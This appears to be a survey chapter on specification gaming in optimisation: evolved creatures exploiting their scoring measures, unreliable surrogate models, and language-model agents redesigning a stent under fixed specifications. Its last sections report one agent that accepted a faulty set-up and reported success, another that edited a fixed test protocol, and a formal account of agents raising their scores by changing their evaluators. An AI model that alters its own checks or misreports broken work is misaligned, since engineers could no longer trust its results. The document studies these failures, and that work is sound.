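Nesting the controller search inside the body search takes a lot of computation, because even a small change to the body can make a trained controller useless. In the standard searches in *Beyond Task Reward* (Zhang, 2026), the program tried 60 bodies and trained a new controller on each for 600,000 simulation steps, 36 million steps in all. Wang and colleagues' survey also covers methods that merge the two searches. Some train a single program that first builds a body and then moves it. Others calculate derivatives through the simulator and use one gradient to adjust limb lengths and motor commands together.

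Changing the body doesn't always help. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Design Is Powerful and Not Free*, compared co-design with training the controller alone on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach targets among obstacles. For one target, co-design cut the loss to about 0.02 within 20 to 30 generations, while training the controller alone took about 100 generations and levelled off near 0.03. Across many targets, changing the lengths of the arm's links helped mainly with those near obstacles or at the edge of its reach. It made little difference in open space, and in a few places the fixed arm did better.

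### Falling over as a way to travel

The best-known early creatures are from 1994. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents a video of creatures that evolved to swim, walk, jump, follow a target or compete for a green cube. The video includes outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

The creatures consisted of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a small network of sensors and simulated neurons drove them. One set of genetic instructions described both body and network, so the two evolved together instead of in nested searches. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation.

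Some creatures exploited an error in how the simulator handled momentum. They evolved paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves. In real physics, the forces between two parts of the same body cancel, so they cannot push the whole body along. The fault was in the evaluator, and correcting the collision physics would remove it.

Other creatures gained speed by falling over, which needs no error at all. Take a uniform, rigid tower of height $H$ that tips about its foot without slipping. By the time it leans at an angle $\theta$ from vertical, its centre has dropped by $\tfrac{H}{2}(1-\cos\theta)$. The energy released goes into rotation:

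$$mg\,\frac{H}{2}(1-\cos\theta)=\frac12\cdot\frac{mH^2}{3}\,\dot\theta^{\,2}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \dot\theta^{\,2}=\frac{3g}{H}(1-\cos\theta).$$

The tip therefore hits the ground at $\sqrt{3gH}$. The forward speed of the tower's centre is $\tfrac{H}{2}\dot\theta\cos\theta$, which peaks at $\tfrac13\sqrt{gH}$ when $\cos\theta=\tfrac23$. For a 1-metre tower, the centre's forward speed peaks at 1.0 metres per second and the tip hits the ground at 5.4. For a 4-metre tower, these speeds are 2.1 and 10.8 metres per second.

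The simulation conserves energy, so a more accurate simulator would give the same speeds. The fault is in the measure, which rewards the creature for energy it had at the start because it was tall.

A longer trial reduces this advantage without removing it. The tower's centre ends up $H/2$ further forward, so over ten seconds a 1-metre tower averages only 5 centimetres per second. But a 20-metre tower averages 1 metre per second, and a search that controls the height can keep making the tower taller.

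Sims's remedy was to let each creature collapse before scoring it. The program switched off friction and the creature's muscles, then ran the simulation until the centre of mass settled at a stable minimum height. This removes the energy that a body can release just by falling. A tower with a broad base might stay upright and push itself over during scoring, so the remedy is not guaranteed to work.

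In the contest for the cube, a tall creature could win by falling on it. Sims therefore also made each creature start behind an imaginary plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start further back. If the plane slopes at 45 degrees, a tower of height $H$ must stand a distance $H$ behind the plane's lower edge, so its tip lands at that edge when it falls, whatever its height. Some creatures still reached the cube partly by falling forward, but they also had to stretch out towards it.

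A robot can legitimately rely partly on its body's shape to move. Wang and colleagues' survey cites the passive dynamic walker, a machine that walks stably with no software control because of how its body is built. It walks down a slope, so it gets its energy from gravity, as the falling tower does, but it keeps taking steps, while the tower can fall only once. The survey adds that such machines usually manage only a narrow set of behaviours under limited conditions.

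### A corrected measure and a new trick

In Peter Krčah's experiment with jumping creatures, included in Lehman and colleagues' collection, fixing one loophole opened another. Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were towers that scored well without moving.

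Krčah then measured the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some new creatures scored almost ten times as high as the earlier jumpers. They had a heavy head on a long, thin pole, and the foot of the pole was the block being measured. They kicked the foot off the ground and fell head first into a somersault, which swung the foot high into the air.

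Sims had scored jumping differently, by the greatest height of the creature's lowest part at any moment. With $z_i(t)$ for the height of block $i$ at time $t$ and $z_c(t)$ for the height of the centre of gravity, the three measures are

$$\max_t z_c(t),\qquad \max_t z_k(t)\ \text{ with } k=\arg\min_i z_i(0),\qquad \max_t\,\min_i z_i(t).$$

The somersault exploits the middle formula because $k$ stays fixed while another part of the body becomes the lowest. Sims's measure, on the right, uses whichever part is lowest at each moment, so it rises above zero only when the whole body leaves the ground. This is much closer to what people mean by a jump.

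### Limits on limbs

An engineer can also restrict the body instead of correcting the measure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018), David Ha trained a simulated two-legged walker to cross a course while the search also adjusted the size of its limbs within set limits. When Ha removed the limits, the search produced a walker so tall that it could fall over and land at the goal.

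In the main experiments, each limb dimension could differ from the original by at most 75%, so a leg could grow to only 1.75 times its normal length, far too short to span the course. The score still rewarded reaching the goal by any means, but no permitted body could reach it by falling. Ha also tried rewarding smaller legs, which makes the engineer's preference part of the objective.

Limits like these need to be checked after the optimization. If several dimensions of the best design are at their limits, the limits may be all that prevents a degenerate design, or they may be excluding a better one. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, checked this for three simulated robots with between 358 and 688 adjustable parameters and found that no parameter in the optimized designs came within 10% of the edge of its range.

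### Good bodies that score badly at first

Co-design can also fail by settling on a mediocre body too soon. A controller that has adapted to one body usually works less well after the body changes. Suppose the current robot scores 10. A new body scores 6 with the old controller, but each generation of further tuning would add 0.5, so it would match the current robot after eight generations and reach its maximum of 14 after sixteen. Ordinary selection would discard the new body immediately because its initial score is lower.

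Cheney and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy in *Scalable co-optimization of morphology and control in embodied machines*. They evolved simulated soft robots made of small cubes, and allowed each new body time to acquire a suitable controller before it competed with older, well-tuned robots. Their program gave every robot an age and removed a robot only if another scored better and was no older. A change to the body reset the age to zero, while a change to the controller did not.

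With this protection, scores kept improving for longer, and searches that began from very different robots tended to arrive at similar, successful bodies. This supports the explanation that the earlier searches had stopped because new bodies were mismatched with old controllers, not because no better bodies existed. But most changes to a body are harmful, so the program uses part of its computing time to tune controllers for bodies that will never do well. In the example above, protection lasting fewer than eight generations would achieve nothing.

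Training a new controller for every body should avoid the problem, but only if the training lasts long enough. When Zhang retrained eight walking robots with different amounts of training, their median score rose from 4.36 at 300,000 steps to 9.26 at 1.2 million. The main search used 600,000 steps, so it probably favoured both bodies that walk well and bodies whose controllers learn quickly.

Bohlinger and Peters found a similar effect when they used one controller for many bodies. After optimizing the body of Golem, a six-legged robot, they trained the shared controller further on that body alone, which raised the score from 20.3 to 39.1. The extra training made no difference for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. A search that compared two bodies by the shared controller's scores could therefore rank them wrongly if the controller was already close to its best on only one of them.

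### Language models that write bodies and rewards

In most co-design, an engineer writes the reward that trains the controller and keeps it fixed. *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write both the reward and the body's dimensions. Different bodies may need different rewards. In one test, a short-legged robot travelled 109 units by rolling and 37 by jumping, while a long-legged one travelled 5 by rolling and 60 by jumping.

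The model proposed 25 bodies and 5 rewards, and was instructed to make each one quite different from the previous ones. The program then trained a controller for each of the 125 combinations, which took about 15 minutes apiece, and the model alternately revised the bodies and rewards of the best few. The model could not change how the robots were finally scored, so a robot whose reward had taught it a useless habit would lose when the program compared them.

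That final score was the distance travelled divided by the robot's volume, or the height reached for a jumping task. Fang and colleagues chose it to discourage the model from making robots bigger. The table compares their best designs with the standard human-designed robots on three of the eight tasks.

| Task | Score, human design | Score, RoboMoRe | Distance, human design | Distance, RoboMoRe |
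|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 68 | 31,038 | 12.4 | 165.2 |
| Half-Cheetah | 11,975 | 495,374 | 253.7 | 135.7 |
| Walker | 170 | 6,666 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The new Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot, scored 41 times as high as the human design but travelled only about half as far. Because the score was distance divided by volume, the new robot must have had about one seventy-seventh of the human design's volume. The language model's instructions described the task as running forward as fast as possible, so the new robot was worse for that purpose, though it might be better for someone who mainly wanted to save material. On six of the eight tasks, the new designs also beat the human ones on distance or height.

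Very thin limbs do well under this score. Halving the thickness of every limb cuts the volume to about a quarter, so the score improves if the robot still covers more than a quarter of its previous distance. The simulator treats limbs as rigid, so even very thin ones can't bend or snap. Motor strength is set separately, so thinning the limbs doesn't weaken the motors. The instructions for the Ant, a four-legged robot, required only that the body's dimensions be positive. Sims's creatures had a more realistic limit, because the strength of each joint depended on the cross-section of the parts it connected.

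Changing the body also raised the score more than changing the reward did. On the Half-Cheetah, new rewards alone multiplied the score by 1.6, new bodies alone by 14, and both together by 26. Because the score also depends on the body's volume, these factors don't measure how much better the robots ran.

### Predicting a body's score instead of testing it

To avoid training a new controller for every body, Bohlinger and Peters first train a single controller on many randomly altered robots. At the same time, they train a value function, a network that predicts how much reward the controller will collect with a given body. They then freeze both networks and use the value function's gradient to adjust the body so that the predicted reward rises.

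A search that maximizes the prediction alone tends to leave the range of bodies for which it is reliable. Bohlinger and Peters therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference design, normally the manufacturer's robot:

$$\hat J(f)=\bar V(f)-\lambda\,\frac{\lVert f-f_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{d}.$$

$f$ is the list of the $d$ body and control parameters on a common scale, $\bar V$ is the average prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table averages results over three randomly altered starting designs per robot. The reward comes from running the controller in the simulator.

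| Robot | Reward at start | Final reward, $\lambda=100$ | Final reward, $\lambda=0$ | Rise in prediction, $\lambda=100$ | Rise in prediction, $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 8.7 | 2.4 to 5.8 | 2.4 to 6.2 |
| MIT Humanoid | 0.2 | 31.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 to 5.4 | 2.3 to 5.6 |
| Golem | 2.3 | 20.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 to 5.2 | 0.6 to 5.5 |

Without the penalty, the predictions rose slightly further, but the Go2 ended up much worse than it started and the other two robots barely improved. An engineer who looked only at the predictions would have preferred the bad designs.

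Most of the improvement with the penalty came from moving the robot back towards the manufacturer's design. When Bohlinger and Peters ignored the value function and followed only the penalty, the Go2 gained 19.6 points on average, compared with 20.6 for the full method. When the search started from the manufacturer's design, the full method raised the score only from 41.1 to 42.0. The penalty keeps the search safe largely by relying on a robot that already works, and an engineer designing a new kind of robot may not have one.

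### Two walkers with the same score

Two robots can earn nearly the same score in very different ways. Zhang studied simulated soft robots made of up to 25 cells on a five-by-five grid. Some cells are rigid, some are soft, and others lengthen and shorten to produce movement. Two of the walkers scored 10.58 and 10.60 with their own trained controllers, which receive sensor readings from the body at every time step.

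Zhang then replaced each controller with a simple repeating wave that used no sensors. The wave sets the length of active cell $i$, at position $(x_i,y_i)$, to

$$a_i(t)=c+\alpha\sin\!\left(2\pi f t+k_x x_i+k_y y_i+\phi_0\right).$$

The values $c$ and $\alpha$ stay fixed. For each body, the program tries 48 random combinations of the frequency $f$, the two wave numbers $k_x$ and $k_y$, and the starting phase $\phi_0$, and keeps the best. Zhang repeats this three times and averages the results. The walker that had scored 10.58 fell to 5.93, and the one that had scored 10.60 fell to 2.12.

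Which of the two robots scores higher depends on the wave that drives them. When Zhang used another simple wave, which set each cell's timing by its number in the file instead of its position, the order reversed, with the first robot scoring 1.66 and the second 2.06. Across 874 bodies and three tasks, the rank correlation between scores under the two waves was only 0.50 to 0.63. Timing by number is flawed because renumbering the cells of the same body changes its score, but two waves based on position also gave considerably different results on the walking task. The test therefore measures how well a body works with one particular kind of simple controller.

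The ordinary task score predicted this quantity poorly. It explained 39% of the variation on flat ground, 33% when the robot had to carry a box, and 10% on a staircase. Zhang also could not predict the quantity from nine measurements of a body's geometry.

An even simpler controller can directly test for tricks like the falling tower. Zhang tested 119 of the bodies with every active cell held at one constant length. On flat ground, the median score was 0.06, compared with 6.81 for the trained controllers, so the typical walker there was not getting its score by toppling from its starting position. There could still be a few exceptions, but running the same test on each finalist would reveal them with little extra work.

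Zhang also used the simple wave to choose between finished designs. Among bodies within 5% of a search's best task score, the program picked the one that did best with the wave. In all eight searches that offered a choice, this body was different from the top scorer, and its task score was at most 0.10 lower. In six of the eight, it also did better with another type of wave that wasn't used to make the choice. Using the simple wave during the search was less successful. It improved the result in three of five comparisons, and Zhang had required four in advance.

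Robots selected for their ability to walk with a simple wave did not cope better with sensor noise, failed cells or delays than robots selected for task score alone. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that such bodies are easier to build.

None of the robots in Zhang's or Fang and colleagues' experiments has been built. Bohlinger and Peters ran their controller on three real robots, but with the manufacturers' bodies, so those tests don't show how the altered designs would perform. Some earlier optimized designs have been built. Zhang credits Lipson and Pollack with building the first evolved machines in 2000, and Zhang and colleagues cite a soft gripper that beat manual designs in physical tests after an optimizer had chosen its stiffness and grasping positions together.

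Retraining a new body's controller is a cheaper first test than building the body. One design that Zhang's screening selected scored 9.05 in the original search but only 2.02 after retraining with twice as many steps.

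## Neural surrogates and language-model agents in the design loop

Training a controller for every robot body takes so long that Bohlinger and Peters used a network's predictions instead. Engineers do the same when simulating the airflow around a car or the behaviour of a circuit takes too long. They train a surrogate, a fast learned model, on past simulations, and the optimizer uses its predictions as scores. Language-model agents, by contrast, replace the search method. They read simulation results and propose the next design, which an ordinary simulation still scores.

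### Why a search finds the surrogate's errors

Suppose a surrogate's predictions are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If all the candidates are equally good, the one with the highest prediction is the one the surrogate overestimates most. Its predicted score is typically about $2.5\sigma$ too high with 100 candidates and $3.9\sigma$ too high with 10,000. Ma and Zhao (2026) call this excess the "selection tax" in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* and prove that it averages at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$ for $N$ candidates, provided that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution.

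Candidates usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true values and the errors follow independent normal distributions with standard deviations $\tau$ and $\sigma$, the error makes up on average

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

of the winner's predicted lead over the average candidate. If $\sigma$ is half of $\tau$, that is a fifth, however many candidates there are. Picking the highest prediction is then still a good way to find a design, but the design won't perform as well as predicted.

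Systematic errors cause worse failures. A surrogate is usually accurate near its training designs but can greatly overestimate performance elsewhere, and a gradient search finds such regions quickly. Suppose the error has a slope of about $s$ in each of $d$ design variables. A step of length $r$ in a random direction typically changes the error by about $rs$, but a step in the direction where the error grows fastest changes it by $rs\sqrt d$. With 1,000 variables, the step in the fastest-growing direction changes the error about 32 times as much as a typical random step.

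Testing the surrogate on designs held back from its training does not rule this out, because the test averages over many designs and the optimizer picks only one. *HFORD* (2026) describes an "optimization illusion" in the design of on-chip inductors, where the surrogate's best design seems to match its target almost perfectly but misses it in an electromagnetic simulation, even when the surrogate is accurate on held-out data. If a surrogate badly overrates 1% of candidates, the chance that the design it ranks highest among 100 is one of them can be as high as $1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$.

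A surrogate that overrates many candidates may still never overrate its top-rated one, if the candidates it overrates are all poor ones that never reach the top. Ma and Zhao fitted two surrogates with the same recipe, which overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each was used to select the best of 1,000 candidates, one never overrated the selected candidate by more than the set tolerance, and the other always did. They therefore recommend testing a surrogate by repeatedly drawing a group of candidates and properly evaluating the one it rates highest. Their tasks were choosing settings for learning programs and layouts for neural networks, and they knew every candidate's true score.

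Physical design has similar failures. Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, trained networks to predict a power converter's gain and voltage ripple from its component values. They then searched for designs with the best predicted trade-offs between the two. When they checked those designs in a circuit simulator, the results differed sharply from the predictions in all ten runs. They attribute this mainly to the ripple, whose rare extreme values are hard to learn.

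Full simulations have largely confirmed the predictions of other surrogates. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) describes optimizing a type of car body that was missing from the surrogate's original training data. After adaptation to the new shape, the surrogate predicted a drag coefficient of 0.2599 for the optimized body, down from 0.2745. A full flow simulation gave 0.2541, so the real improvement was larger than predicted. In *D-JEPA* (2026), a surrogate ranked four submarines and four wings in the same order as the flow simulation. Each set included the design with the worst prediction and one from the middle of the range, which made the ranking easier to get right. *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels* (2026) compared an agent's edits with random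 ones, and the surrogate and the simulation agreed on which was better in 116 of 120 pairs. The pairs reused the same 30 starting designs, so they are not 120 independent tests.

When a surrogate is used to choose designs, ranking them correctly matters more than predicting their exact values. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate's choice is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best available if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two designs whose true values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Some methods listed in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) accordingly train surrogates to rank designs.

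### Conservative scores and real simulations

One remedy is to make the surrogate pessimistic about unfamiliar designs. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the surrogate $\hat f$ by minimizing

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\bigr]+\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\bigl[\hat f(x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\bigl[\hat f(x)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

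The first term fits the surrogate to the known designs $x$ and their scores $y$ in the data $D$. During training, a gradient search on the unfinished surrogate generates another set of designs, $\mu$. The second term lowers the surrogate's predictions for those designs and raises them for the known ones. This trains the surrogate to give low scores to the designs it would otherwise be most likely to overestimate.

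If $\alpha$ is too small, the surrogate's predictions for unfamiliar designs are still too high, and if it is too large, the search cannot move away from known designs. Trabucco and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ automatically to keep the difference between the two average predictions below a set limit. The final search starts from the best known design and takes 50 steps, the same number as in training, so it should stay among designs for which training has corrected the surrogate's predictions.

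*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with others on eight tasks. The table gives normalized scores for four of them, where higher is better. The third column shows a plain gradient search on one surrogate, and the fourth shows a search on the lowest of five surrogates' predictions.

| Task | Best known design | Plain search | Lowest of five | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
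| Ant (robot body) | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| Hopper (robot controller) | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 2.056 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.439 |

On the Ant task, the plain search did much worse than simply keeping the best known design, and conservative training reversed this. On the superconductor task, the plain search scored higher, but another learned model scored the designs, because a true score would require making and measuring the material. The plain search may have found better superconductors, or materials that both models overrate. Each score is for the best of 128 proposed designs, so an engineer would have to test all 128 to get the same benefit.

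An engineer can instead restrict the search to designs for which the surrogate is reliable. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) does this while optimizing an aircraft's shape and manoeuvres together. It requires the surrogate to be reliable only near the flight conditions that the current best manoeuvres pass through, and it updates those conditions as the design changes. Requiring reliability under all flight conditions would reject good designs because of conditions they never meet.

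The most direct remedy is to keep simulating. Ma and Zhao's rule is that predictions may be used to choose what to try next, but only true evaluations may support a conclusion. In one test, a search that relied on a surrogate trained only on below-average candidates reported a score of 0.43, while the true score was 0.34. When the search used the same surrogate but made its final choice from true evaluations, it wasted some evaluations but did not report a false score.

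*Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction* (Lei, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule inside the simulation. A surrogate predicts the airflow around a wing section, and a conventional solver uses the prediction as its starting guess and iterates until the flow equations are satisfied. A poor prediction should then mainly add computing time. In a wing optimization, each generation ran 15.5 times as fast as with conventional simulation alone.

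### Generated designs with floating material

Some networks train on thousands of optimized layouts, then generate a new one directly from the loads and the material allowance, without a search. A common training method compares the generated layout with the example cell by cell. In EngiBench's beam layouts, which have 50 by 100 cells, one missing cell can cut a thin bar in two while changing 0.02% of the layout.

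Felten and colleagues report that some generated beams had disconnected members and that between 68% and almost 100% exceeded the material allowance, depending on the network. About wing sections, they report that 30% of one network's designs could not be simulated, mostly because breaks in the outline prevented the program from building a mesh. A network that builds its outlines from smooth curves reduced that share to 1.4%.

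*Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026) adds a connectivity term to training, which starts from the main structure, spreads through neighbouring material and penalizes any material it cannot reach. *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (2025) distinguishes isolated islands from weak or broken connections, which are harder to detect automatically. It trains a reward model on human labels of both faults and uses it to steer the generator away from them. This works on the examples shown, but the reward model is learned, so it can be wrong about designs unlike those that people labelled. A connected layout may also be too weak, which only a simulation can show.

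### A language model redesigns a stent

Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra a part that was much harder to redesign, along with a real simulation. The part was a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that a balloon expands to hold a blood vessel open. Eight links join its five rings, and each ring is a zigzag of struts with twelve bends called crowns. Expansion bends the crowns permanently, and because magnesium alloys tolerate less stretching than the metals used in permanent stents, damage begins at the crowns.

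The agent could set about 1,650 values, from the width of all the struts to small bumps on the edge of a single crown. It was allowed 15 simulations, including one of the original design, and each took about two hours. The objective $Q$ was the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 crowns, where a crown's strain is the average of its five most strained cells. The expanded stent had to be as wide inside as the original, and it could not shorten more during expansion or use more metal than the original did. The limits on width and shortening had small tolerances.

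The agent wrote design files, and a fixed program built, meshed, simulated and scored each one. Between rounds, the agent could analyse the full results with its own code. Its best design, the thirteenth, met every limit and lowered $Q$ by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085. One of its first three designs had already lowered $Q$ by 24%, but it exceeded the shortening limit the agent had been given. The language-model calls cost $19.44.

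Most of the agent's designs used two or three crown shapes, each repeated around the stent, so they took only 27 to 40 values to describe instead of 1,650. An ordinary optimizer could handle the smaller number, but someone would first have to choose the shapes.

### Four loopholes

Starostina and colleagues closed four loopholes in advance. They fixed the objective, limits and tolerances before the first call to the model, so they could not choose a favourable reading of the results later. A design that failed to build, mesh or solve used up a simulation and never counted as valid, so no method could gain by breaking the program.

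The third rule was that no limit could be a percentage. The original stent is 38.74 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.43%. A 41 mm stent that shortened by the same amount would shorten by only 3.25%, though its ends would move just as far. A limit of 3.43% would let the longer stent shorten by 1.41 mm. This mattered because in earlier trials, a model that knew the part was a stent had lengthened it in two of its three answers. The final limits were therefore in millimetres, including a maximum length of 41 mm. Because the number of rings was fixed, the agent could not get around a limit in millimetres by removing a ring, which would probably have made the stent shorten less.

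Under the fourth rule, Starostina and colleagues counted two designs as different only if their scores differed by more than 0.004, because building and meshing practically the same design again changes its score slightly. They measured this noise by rebuilding four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner. All four rebuilds scored slightly worse than the originals. They had expected this, because the originals were the best designs of their runs and had probably benefited from lucky errors. This is the selection tax again, in an ordinary simulation, but it was small here. The winning stent scored 0.1088 when rebuilt.

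### What the model knew and what it read

In the simulation, three fixed points on the middle ring keep the stent from sliding or turning, but they also put artificial loads on the six nearest crowns. Starostina and colleagues chose a percentile as the objective partly for this reason. Moving the points to another ring lowered the highest crown strain by 10% but $Q$ by only 1.4%.

In an early trial, GPT-6 Astra was asked for a single improved design. With the full description, it suggested struts of uniform width, which lowered $Q$ by 7.5%. A second version of the prompt kept all the numbers but replaced every physical term with a neutral name, such as "p1" for a design value. The model then moved a link away from a crown next to one of the fixed points, which avoided the artificial load without lowering $Q$, and the stent shortened by 66% more. Without the physical terms, the prompt gave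 little indication that the high strain there came from the supports and not from the stent. Each version was run only once, so the trial shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

Starostina and colleagues also tested whether the agent used the simulation results at all. They replayed the run up to the first results and shuffled the strains among crowns of the same kind. The agent then made 18 predictions of which crowns would be most strained. Fourteen were for crowns among the five that the shuffled results showed as most strained, and only one was for a crown among the five that were actually most strained. The agent therefore relied on the results it received, so an error in them would also have misled it.

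### An optimizer that met its own target

Tosca, a commercial shape optimizer, had the same number of simulations. It moves the mesh's surface points, about 17,600 on the stent, in small steps. Its target was the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, which excluded small patches around the links and supports.

Tosca lowered $Q$ by 10% in its first three simulations, then lost part of the gain. Its own target kept falling, to 39% below the start, while strain built up in the fixed patches, which the target did not cover. Including them might not have helped, because the material data ended at a strain of 0.177 and the model held stress at its maximum beyond that, even in the worst cell, where strain reached 0.47. Tosca did better when it started from the agent's early design with uniform struts, lowering $Q$ by a further 14%, or 12% on fresh meshes.

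Starostina and colleagues do not claim that Tosca cannot optimize this stent. They gave the agent the real objective and limits, but gave Tosca a substitute objective without the limits on width and shortening. They also ran Tosca with its standard settings, and an expert might succeed with a different target or smaller steps. They did try two set-ups closer to the real objective, but neither improved on the original stent in the simulations Tosca ran. The agent also had an advantage in its controls, because GPT-6 Astra had requested changes in pilot sessions that it could not yet make, and Starostina and colleagues added controls for them before the main run.

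They also compared the methods on an example supplied with Tosca, in which the goal is to lower the peak stress in a plate with a hole. Agents based on four language models beat Tosca in 9 of 12 runs. Tosca's best plate had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals on its own mesh but 109.4 on a finer one, because the optimizer had made a sharp step in the edge that the coarse mesh could not resolve. The coarse mesh also understated the peak stress in the agents' designs, by 4 to 10%. The plate is simple enough that an agent could have written its own solver to get around the limit on simulations. The instructions forbade this, and a check of the agents' code found no violations.

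### The check in a fuller model

The simulation in the loop covered only the stent's expansion, not the earlier step in which a doctor's team crimps the stent onto the balloon, bending the crowns the other way. Dirk Steglich, a colleague at the same research centre, ran the original stent and one of the agent's pilot designs through an existing model of the whole process, which the agent never saw. That model includes damage and uses a different magnesium alloy. It took 17 hours to run for the original and 39 for the agent's design.

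| Measure | Agent's design compared with the original |
|---|---|
| $Q$ in the simulation used for the search | 25% lower |
| 90th percentile of crown strain, full model | 14% lower |
| Most strained crown, full model | 24% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot, full expansion | 63% lower |
| Metal past the damage threshold | 8.6%, up from 7.0% |
| Crimping force | about 16% higher |

The improvement also appears in the second model, but it is little more than half as large on the measure closest to the objective. Two results got worse, both because of what the specification left out. The objective measured only the most strained crowns, so the agent spread the strain over more metal, and more of it passed the threshold at which small pores in the metal begin to join. The search never simulated crimping, so nothing discouraged a design that is harder to crimp, and some neighbouring crown tips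 touched when the stent was fully crimped. The final design, with the 32% improvement, has not been checked in this way.

### Why people wrote the simulation set-up

Starostina and colleagues let the agent change the stent but not the loads, the material, the supports or the scoring. They set these limits because of a separate test, in which six language models had to write a whole study from a plain description. The task was to shape a bar so that it strains as little as possible when pulled, without adding metal or reducing the pulling force. The known answer is a bar of uniform width.

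Five of the models produced a study that measured the right thing in ten of eleven sessions, and nine of those ten found the uniform bar. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, produced a correct study in only one of nine sessions. In five sessions it never got the first simulation to run, though three of these took place before the researchers fixed a fault in how error messages reached the model. In the other three, it accepted a set-up that ran but measured something else, and reported success. These set-ups had the wrong kind of material, a pulling force of zero or no strain. If nothing pulls the bar, every shape gets a perfect score for low strain.

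GPT-6 Astra passed this test in its only session, so the evidence doesn't show that it would have set up the stent wrongly. But the bar was simple and its answer was known. An error in a new problem would be harder to notice, because a wrong set-up can also produce an impressive improvement. In a related test, another Qwen 3.5 session edited the fixed protocol after a reviewing agent raised a false objection. This is an early example of the problem with agents that can alter their own tests.

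Other systems leave more to the model. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models*, describe a group of agents that turn a written request into a design concept and a CAD model, write the simulation code and then optimize the dimensions. The paper demonstrates the system on a turbine blade, a machine-tool column and a heat sink. The modelling agent corrects code that fails to run and compares images of the part with the description, but neither check would reveal a wrong load in the simulation. The system saves the engineer much of the set-up work, but as with Yang and Wang's system, someone still has to compare the set-up with what the engineer meant.

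### Benchmarks of engineering agents

The advantage of language models depends on the number of design values. Starostina and colleagues also tested a single crown with only four values and twelve new simulations per run. Bayesian optimization lowered the peak strain by 8.6 to 15.4%, and the language-model sessions that used all their simulations lowered it by 10.1 to 22.3%. Before running the conventional methods, the researchers decided to count a language model as better only if it beat the median Bayesian run in at least two of three sessions. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro did so. With few values, a conventional optimizer can search the whole range by itself. On the stent, the researchers tested only one language model, in one pilot series and one main run, so the spread between runs is unknown.

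*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader benchmark, EngDesign, with 101 tasks in nine fields, including controllers, structures, circuits and robots. Most tasks have many acceptable answers, so a program simulates each submission, checks it against the requirements, and gives partial credit for meeting some of them. Every task has a reference design that meets all its requirements, and specialists in each field reviewed the tasks.

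The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.38% of attempts, and no model passed any of the analogue circuit tasks. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones such as GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark also measures a different skill from the stent study, because the models made separate attempts at each task instead of improving one design over many simulations. Repeated improvement against the same score gives a model more chances to find gaps in it, so EngDesign's pass rates are a poor guide to how often an agent in a long design run would return a degenerate design.

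## AI systems that can alter their own code, tools or tests

The agent that redesigned the stent could not change the loads, the limits or the scoring, because people had fixed them in advance. Many AI agents, by contrast, write and run programs on the same computer as the tests that score them, and some edit the code that controls their own behaviour. Such an agent may be able to raise its score by changing the tests instead of the design.

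### When the optimizer can reach the evaluator

Let $J(x,M)$ be the score that evaluator $M$ gives to design $x$. An ordinary optimizer solves

$$\max_x J(x,M_0),$$

where $M_0$ is fixed. Even co-design, which lets the search change a robot's body, only enlarges the choice of $x$. If some action $a$ can turn $M_0$ into another evaluator $M(a)$, the problem becomes

$$\max_{x,\,a} J\bigl(x,M(a)\bigr).$$

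Letting the system change its evaluator cannot lower the best possible score, because the system can still leave the evaluator alone. How well the design serves its purpose, $V(x)$, does not depend on $a$, so an action that changes only the evaluator can raise $J$ without improving $V$.

Effort is limited in practice, so changing the test competes with improving the design. As an illustration, suppose an agent has 100 hours. Spending $d$ hours on the design gives it a true quality of $10\sqrt d$, and each remaining hour makes the test easier by $b$ points:

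$$V=10\sqrt d,\qquad J=10\sqrt d+b\,(100-d).$$

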